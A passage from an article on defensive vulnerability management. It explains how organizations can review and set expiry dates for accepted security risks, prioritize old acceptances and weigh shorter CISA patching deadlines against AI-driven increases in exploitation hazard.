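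The result is partly built into the simulation, which rewarded the attacker more for getting close to the databases and used a definition of importance that led the defender to the same machines. Della Penna and colleagues defend this as realistic for attackers who have a specific goal. It is less realistic for the PaperCut attacker, who took whatever the agents could open. When the simulated attacker only wanted to knock the databases offline, which takes a single step, 81 percent of attacks in the same network still succeeded, even when the defender patched the important machines first with high effort.

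The simulation also leaves out things that matter when reviewing an accepted exposure. Its patches never break anything, its exploits don't get cheaper, and none of its defenders follow CISA's table. The attacker didn't practice against a defender, so it couldn't learn to avoid the best-protected machines. The results suggest that CISA's four answers need a fifth, about what the machine holds or gives access to, which the organization has to supply.

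### Reviewing old acceptances

An acceptance is easier to review if it records why the signer thought the system was safe. The reasons "no exploit exists", "nobody would attack us" and "the machine is off the network" correspond to the three parts of the hazard. The first two are going out of date quickly, but the third remains valid until somebody changes the network.

The expiry date should depend on that reason and on the size of the loss. Suppose the hazard in the worked example jumps from 0.1 to 0.5 percent the day after the manager signs. Each month the company fails to notice, it takes on $10,000 in expected loss to save $5,000 in rent, a net cost of $5,000. The mistake can cost $60,000 with annual reviews and $15,000 with quarterly ones, so the three extra reviews are well worth half a day of somebody's time. If a system's loss would be only $50,000, the same jump adds just $200 a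 month to the expected loss, and an annual review is enough.

Freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. When an organization accepts a serious risk because nobody has an exploit, six months is therefore a sensible upper limit for that acceptance.

Some events should reopen an acceptance before it expires:

- CISA lists the flaw, or a credible report of attacks appears anywhere.
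- Somebody publishes a working exploit, or shows that a model can build one for that type of flaw.
- The system becomes reachable from the internet, or a compensating control fails a test.
- The system gets new data or a new connection that raises the loss.
- A patch, a hotpatch or a cheaper replacement becomes available.

The last one is easy to forget because it has nothing to do with attackers. If an exposure was accepted because a restart was too disruptive, that reason no longer applies once the patch can be installed without one.

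An organization with hundreds of old acceptances can't redo them all at once. If the signer recorded an estimate of the hazard, the reviewer can calculate a margin, the factor by which the hazard would have to rise before the acceptance was no longer worthwhile. In the example, that is 0.32 ÷ 0.1, or 3.2. Acceptances with a margin below 2 come first, because the decision changes even at the low end of the range. Those between 2 and 12 need a closer look at the three parts. Those above 12 can usually wait for their expiry date, except for rare software, where the old hazard may have been so low that a multiplier of 12 is too small.

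Most acceptances probably have no such estimate, because few administrators make formal risk assessments. For those, the reviewer can use CISA's table, answering "yes" on automation unless there is a reason not to. Among systems with the same deadline, the reviewer can start with those that hold, or lead to, whatever the organization would be harmed most by losing.

Somebody may already have used an old exposure by the time it is closed. In the simulation, an attacker who had set up a lasting foothold kept access after the defender patched the machine, and real attackers do the same. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, CISA's guidance tells agencies to save the contents of a computer's memory before patching urgent flaws, because that evidence disappears when the machine shuts down. A manager who skips this step when patching a server after two years of exposure may leave an intruder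 with access to it.

FedRAMP's new rules also show accepted vulnerabilities to the people who would bear part of the loss. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that cloud companies must report their accepted vulnerabilities every quarter. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) recommends that agencies using those services normally review only overdue and accepted vulnerabilities above a certain impact rating. A hospital could do something similar by sending its list of accepted vulnerabilities to its board, which is accountable for losses that the radiology department isn't.

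### The case against shortening every deadline

If AI has raised the hazard of almost every flaw, the simplest response is to cut every deadline, say from 30 days to three, but some people who know the work well doubt that organizations could manage it. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalog, wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline, and that he expected such deadlines to be frequent, according to CyberScoop. The law firm Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) calls the directive's timelines "bordering on unrealistic" and warns that companies may mistake them for a schedule everyone should follow.

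A deadline that covers everything also no longer helps staff decide what to fix first. If a team can fix 100 flaws in three days and 1,000 are due, it will probably start with the easy ones. The simulation suggests that faster patching achieves little in the wrong order. When the defender patched in order of severity, tripling the speed cut successful data thefts only from 100 to 83 percent.

Patching quickly can do more harm than good on machines where the hazard is still low, because the patch may be faulty. Waiting for others to find a patch's faults is worthwhile until the hazard reaches about 0.12 percent a month. If an internal machine had a hazard of 0.01 percent a month and AI made attacks on it ten times as likely, its hazard would rise to about 0.1 percent, still below that threshold.

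Faster patching can also leave another step as the bottleneck. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models attackers multiplying while defenders find and patch flaws. In its numerical example, AI speeds up both sides, but finding flaws becomes the defenders' slowest step, and the expected number of exploits goes from finite to infinite even though patching is faster. Real attackers run out of targets, so the infinite total is an artifact of the model. The bottleneck also occurs in practice, since a three-day patching deadline does not protect a server missing from the inventory.

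These objections are weakest where patching takes almost no work or downtime. For an office laptop that updates itself and restarts overnight, waiting saves almost nothing, so the threshold hazard is close to zero and a deadline of a few days is right however much AI has changed the hazard. The objections are strongest for an isolated machine that needs a long outage to patch. There, a tested barrier and a risk acceptance that expires in a few months may be safer than a deadline the owner will miss.
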